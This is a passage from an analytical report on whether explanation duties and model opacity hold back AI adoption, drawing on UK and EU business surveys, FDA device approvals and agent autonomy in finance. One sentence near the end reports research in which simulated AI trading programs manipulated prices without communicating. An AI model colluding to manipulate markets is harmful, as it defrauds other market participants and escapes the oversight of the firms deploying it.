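With these figures, the duty would lower adoption by 20 percentage points when agencies had no good tool and by only four when they had one. The tool would raise adoption by 18 points under the duty and by two without it. Explanations would then speed up adoption mainly because the law required them, and better tools would reverse most of the drop that the law caused. If the tool instead raised adoption by 18 points with or without the duty, agencies would seem to want explanations for their own reasons, and repealing the duty would not give them the explanations they lacked.

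Chance alone would typically shift the difference between two groups of this size by about five points, and by more if many of the plans came from the same few agencies. The study could therefore detect the 20-point effect but not the four-point one. Researchers would have to record plans before the lots were drawn, or the agencies under the duty might stop writing them down. Researchers would also have to follow the tenants, because a duty that lowered the launch rate would still be worth having if it stopped only systems that wrongly rejected good tenants.

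Part of this could happen in the EU's regulatory sandboxes, which are programmes in which companies develop AI systems under a regulator's supervision. FPF notes that every member state must have at least one in operation by 2 August 2027. Regulators could record every project at the start, note why companies change or abandon them, and offer tested explanation tools to a random half. Companies would still owe people the explanations that the GDPR requires, so a sandbox could test the effect of the tools but not what would happen without the duty. Participation would also be voluntary, so the companies most put off by the rules might never apply.

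## What organisations report, and how far opaque systems have spread

Most of the evidence on what holds back AI adoption comes from surveys of organisations. These surveys can show how often managers name explainability as an obstacle and how it compares with cost or a shortage of skills. They are less reliable for predicting what managers would do if the obstacle disappeared. The opaque systems that organisations already use provide a partial check on the survey answers.

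### UK financial firms

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms behave, surveyed firms about possible constraints on their use of AI, including explainability. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports ratings from 118 banks, insurers and other firms. The table shows the percentage of firms that gave each rating.

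| Constraint | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of skills | 25 | 32 | 24 |
| Data protection and privacy rules | 23 | 29 | 10 |
| Safety, security and robustness | 19 | 32 | 30 |
| Transparency and explainability | 16 | 38 | 25 |
| Resilience and cybersecurity rules | 12 | 22 | 17 |
| Rules on the treatment of customers | 5 | 21 | 23 |

Explainability ranks fourth by the share of firms that called it a large constraint. The share that called it a medium or large constraint is 54%, just behind skills at 57% and slightly ahead of data protection and safety. With 118 firms, a percentage point is about one firm, so these small gaps mean little. The firms seem to have seen explainability as a common difficulty but seldom as the decisive one, and 75% of them were already using AI.

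Among firms that used AI or planned to, 46% said they only partly understood the AI technologies in their operations, and 34% claimed complete understanding. The Bank of England attributes the partial understanding largely to models bought from other companies. Yet 81% of the firms using AI applied some explanation method, and 64% used Shapley values. Perhaps these methods didn't meet the firms' needs, a complaint made by most of the language-processing specialists whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed. Or the firms may have wanted something else, such as information that a supplier was withholding.

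The ratings also don't separate the two claims about adoption. A lender whose lawyers feared the regulator and a lender whose loan officers distrusted the model could both have answered "medium". Although the survey listed "appropriate transparency and explainability" as a non-regulatory constraint, regulation may still have influenced the answers, because a bank's risk staff may insist on explanations if they expect the bank's supervisor to ask for them.

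The regulators published their next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded, that 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, and that 86% of respondents used AI. The regulators warned against comparing the 86% closely with the earlier 75%, because the survey's respondents and scope had changed.

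Firms reported knowing much less about the AI systems they had bought than about those they had built. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of internally developed systems and 24% of third-party ones. For third-party systems, 81% relied on contracts and the supplier's assurances. Limited transparency was a major constraint on adopting third-party AI for 34%, behind security and resilience at 40%. This question covered only third-party systems, so the result doesn't show that concern about explainability has doubled since 2024.

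A supplier could remove some of this opacity without making its model easier to follow. If the invented lender bought a credit model, it might be satisfied with details of the training data, test results on borrowers like its own and a list of known faults, none of which an attribution chart would supply. Wraight also reports that 54% of respondents had trouble applying model-risk management principles to suppliers' models. This fits what supervisors have said about the difficulty of dealing with models whose owners disclose little.

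Limited knowledge has evidently not stopped firms from using bought-in AI for important work. Third-party products made up 53% of the systems that firms rated highly material in 2026, up from 35% in 2024. A system is highly material if it matters a great deal to the firm, for instance because of the money or the number of customers involved. The category can include a risk-monitoring system that makes no lending decisions, so we can infer little from the increase about decisions that people might want to contest.

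Firms have also said little against the rules when their supervisor asked. In late 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, held roundtables on barriers to AI adoption. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that participants broadly supported the existing approach and saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules. Explainability came up in separate sessions with chief risk officers, as one of several practical issues in managing models. Banks may not complain freely to their supervisor, but they do complain about rules they consider ruinous, and there is no sign of such complaints here.

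In a 2026 poll of 300 bank executives by the research company FT Longitude, 63% said they would consider less transparent AI if it performed better. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks, sponsored the poll. Executives who would consider an opaque model may not end up using one, because their bank's validation team can reject it.

A lack of explanations can delay a model even when a team eventually approves it. In interviews in regulated industries, some people said validation took three times longer than planned because explanations were missing. The plans may have been too optimistic, and the interviews cannot show how common such delays are. But they do point to an effect that adoption figures miss, since a bank counts as an adopter whether it launches a model in March or September.

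### Why other businesses do not use AI

Outside finance, most businesses without AI have not got far enough towards adopting it for explainability to stop them. *AI Adoption Research* (2026), a study by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), surveyed 3,500 businesses with at least five employees by telephone in early 2025. When asked what prevented or had previously prevented them from adopting AI, 71% said they had not identified a use for it and 60% said they lacked skills or knowledge. Fewer cited unclear regulation (28%), cost (23%) or ethical concerns (22%).

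The survey did not list explainability among the reasons for not using AI. A manager who worried about it would have had to choose unclear regulation, ethical concerns or "other", which only 5% chose. The survey so cannot show how many businesses held back because a system was opaque. It does show that most held back for a more basic reason. They had no task for an AI system, so they had no reason to ask how one works.

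DSIT also asked businesses how much each barrier they had named mattered. Of those that named ethical concerns, 80% rated them significant, compared with 76% for cost and 72% for unclear regulation. These percentages have different bases, so I multiplied each by the share of businesses that named the barrier, which gives about 18% of all businesses for ethics, 17% for cost and 20% for regulation. A few businesses feel strongly about ethics, but it is not the main barrier for the rest.

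Of the businesses intending to adopt AI, 43% named unclear regulation as a concern, compared with 28% of all businesses. Concerns about explainability could also be more common among businesses that plan to adopt AI. The invented lender would discover that it could not explain a neural network's refusals only after someone had proposed using one. By then, it would have found a use for AI and probably some of the skills needed to adopt it.

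The share of EU businesses that cite legal uncertainty as a reason for not using AI depends heavily on which firms are counted. Euronews (2026) puts the share at 7.5% of European businesses. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from Bulgaria's chamber of commerce (BCCI), gives 53.6%, but only among firms that had considered AI. The two figures would be consistent if roughly one firm in seven had considered AI and not adopted it. Readers who see only one figure, without its base, could conclude that the law hardly matters or that it stops more than half of firms.

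Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that among firms that had considered AI, 70.3% gave a lack of expertise as a reason for not using it, 52.7% gave worries about data protection, and 17.8% said AI would not be useful. The survey has no separate category for explainability. A firm that doubts it could explain a decision to a court might tick "legal uncertainty", but so might a firm that worries about copyright.

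Legal obstacles ranked lower in more recent British data. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) found in June 2026 that 41% of businesses with at least ten employees had met no barrier to adopting AI in the previous three months. Businesses most often cited lack of expertise and cost as barriers, and mentioned regulation less often. However, the survey leaves out finance, insurance, public administration, and publicly provided health care and education. DSIT included finance but left out health, education and public administration. The excluded sectors are where people most often argue that decisions need explaining, so the low ranking of legal obstacles is better evidence about shops and hotels than about lenders, hospitals or welfare offices.

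DSIT's researchers also held 100 longer interviews, in which most businesses said that their doubts about trusting AI had not prevented or delayed its use. Businesses without AI were more likely to distrust it, often because they had little idea how it would work in their business. This is a different problem from not knowing why a model produced an output, so a demonstration on the company's own invoices would probably help more than an explanation of the model's reasoning.

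### Who answers the surveys

Estimates of how many organisations use AI vary widely, even within one country and one year. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), the second round of the DSIT study, draws on interviews with 3,503 UK businesses between January and April. In *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds*, Ingham (2026) reports that AI use had doubled in a year, from 16% to 32%. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and put AI use at 69% overall. The table compares results for the UK.

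| Source | Who answered | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ingham, on the government study | People responsible for technology at UK businesses | 32% |
| ONS, business survey | UK businesses with ten or more employees, excluding finance | 35% |
| ONS, survey of individuals | Working people in Great Britain, about use for work or education | 55% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Senior executives at UK firms | 71% |
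| DIGIT, on the regulators' survey | UK financial firms | 86% |

The figures vary partly because the firms differ in size and industry, and partly because surveys differ in what they count as use. The ONS notes that executives tend to take a broad view of the whole company, which produces higher figures. Employees may also use chatbots without their employer's knowledge. A manager who doesn't know that staff paste customers' complaints into a chatbot can't say whether its opacity bothered those staff.

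Surveys also tend to reach organisations that are interested in the subject. Suppose 600 of 1,000 firms use AI, and 200 of the other 400 avoid it because they cannot explain its outputs. If 20% of the users but only 5% of the non-users answer a survey on AI, the results will cover 120 users and 20 non-users, of whom 10 avoid AI because it is opaque. In that sample, 86% of firms use AI and 7% avoid it because it is opaque, when the true figures are 60% and 20%. These numbers are invented, but voluntary surveys are likely to err in the same direction. The regulators present their 2026 results as evidence about the firms that took part.

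Large users can also dominate results given as percentages of systems. Wraight reports that ten firms accounted for 43% of all the AI systems in the 2026 survey, while almost half of firms had ten systems or fewer. Big institutions can afford validation teams and specialists in explanation, whereas a small lender might have more trouble with an opaque model. It might also buy one and trust the supplier.

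Firms' accounts of themselves are also hard to check. No regulator examined the 77% of firms that claimed deep knowledge of their own systems, and a bank has reason to sound well informed when its supervisor asks. Some firms may also blame a lack of transparency because it sounds more respectable than the real reason. Such answers would make explainability look more important than it is. Leaving out non-users would make it look less important, and nobody knows which error is larger.

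### Opaque systems in use

Evidence of how organisations use opaque systems avoids some of these problems. In medicine, where people often call explanations essential, regulators have allowed many AI products onto the market without them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of AI-enabled medical devices, which had more than 1,200 entries by mid-2025. Manufacturers have to show that a device is safe and effective or, for most devices, substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but they do not generally have to explain each output.

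One of them, IDx-DR, makes a screening decision by itself. The FDA authorised it in 2018 to check photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes, without requiring a doctor to interpret the images. The decision is either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to test again in a year. In a trial with 900 patients, the software correctly identified about 87% of those who needed a referral and about 90% of those who did not. Its designers built it around detectors for recognised signs of the disease, such as bleeding, so experts could follow part of its design. But the FDA relied mainly on the trial, much as London recommends for drugs. A specialist also examines each referred patient and can confirm or reject the result.

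The list counts devices that are authorised for sale, and hospitals may hardly use some of them. Explanations can spare a developer some regulation in the United States, because the law exempts certain decision-support software if a doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Opaque software has to go through FDA review, which takes time and money, but the length of the list shows that developers can get it authorised.

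Language models are used on a much larger scale, although nobody can fully explain them. In June 2026 they were the most widely used type of AI among businesses in the ONS survey, with 18% using them. A year earlier, DSIT found that 85% of UK businesses with AI used it to process or generate text. In the EU, 32.7% of people had used generative AI in the previous three months, according to Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), and the share of firms using any kind of AI rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025.

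Uptake has continued in countries where the GDPR applies. In Germany, 37% of firms used AI in 2026, and 73% of those with at least 250 people did, according to *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* from Destatis, the federal statistics office. American firms do not appear to be far ahead, if at all. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau paper, reports that 18% of firms were using AI in some part of their business around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The American survey asks a different question and includes very small firms, so these figures cannot show whether European law has slowed adoption.

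Financial firms, which face more demands for explanation than most, have also adopted language models. In the 2024 survey, 17% of AI uses relied on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. In 2026, generative AI accounted for 56% of systems. The two categories overlap but are not identical, and a different set of firms answered. Still, the difference in definitions alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

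The spread of language models is strong evidence that organisations will adopt systems they cannot explain, but weaker evidence that they don't care about explainability. No interpretable model can draft an email or summarise a contract, so a firm that wanted such a tool had to accept an opaque one or go without. The invented lender could use its scorecard instead, so its choice would show more about how much it values explainability. Language models might also have spread even faster if people had been able to tell when to trust them.

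Much of the use is also light. Only 10% of the businesses using AI in the ONS survey said they used it extensively. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed spent an average of 1.5 hours a week with it, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. An organisation may need little reassurance about an AI system to let its staff experiment with it for an hour or two a week.

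### Stakes and autonomy

Organisations have been more cautious about letting AI act alone. In the 2026 survey of UK finance, 80% of the firms that answered the detailed questions had deployed AI agents, and the same share used agents to support human decisions. DIGIT reports that 46% had agents that could act within fixed rules, 22% had agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year to execute trades, make payments or approve outcomes for customers.

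The growth in less important systems supports the same conclusion. Firms rated 7% of their AI systems as highly material in 2026, down from 16% in 2024, although the number of highly material systems rose. They have evidently added many minor tools. Operations and IT accounted for about 31% of all systems. In 2024, firms rated 71% of their uses of foundation models as low in materiality and only 12% as high.

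Opacity could explain this caution. A banker can check an AI-drafted credit memo before the bank lends, but nobody makes that check if an AI agent approves the loan itself. Businesses outside finance also rely on checking. In the DSIT study, 84% of those using AI said that people had at least some input into its outputs or checked them. One small company had someone who knew the subject read every blog post ChatGPT wrote. Such checks take the place of an explanation, but they use up some of the time AI was supposed to save.

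Other explanations fit the figures equally well. Large financial companies including JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide on trades, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the *Financial Times*. The article mentions research in which simulated trading programs manipulated prices without communicating, because each kept responding to what the others did. Programs that follow similar signals could also all sell at once, and a faulty update from one supplier could disrupt many firms. A bank could still face all three problems even if it could perfectly explain every trade its own agent made.

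Security is another reason to keep a person involved. An agent that can make payments is a target for criminals, whether or not its owner can explain its decisions. Firms also know that a language model may make mistakes without warning, and better testing might reassure them more than an explanation of how the model works internally.

The older figures are some evidence against opacity as the main cause. In 2024, when boosted trees were the most common type of model and most firms using AI applied explanation methods to it, firms gave full autonomy to only 2% of their uses. But the explanations may not have been good enough to justify more autonomy, or firms may have had tasks in mind that nobody would automate completely, however well they understood the system.

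The regulators could learn more by asking firms how much autonomy they give to systems they understand well and to systems they understand poorly, when both can do the same job with a similar error rate. If firms let the first group approve loans but limited the second to drafting memos, opacity would be a likely reason. If they supervised both equally closely, better explanations alone would probably not persuade them to supervise less.
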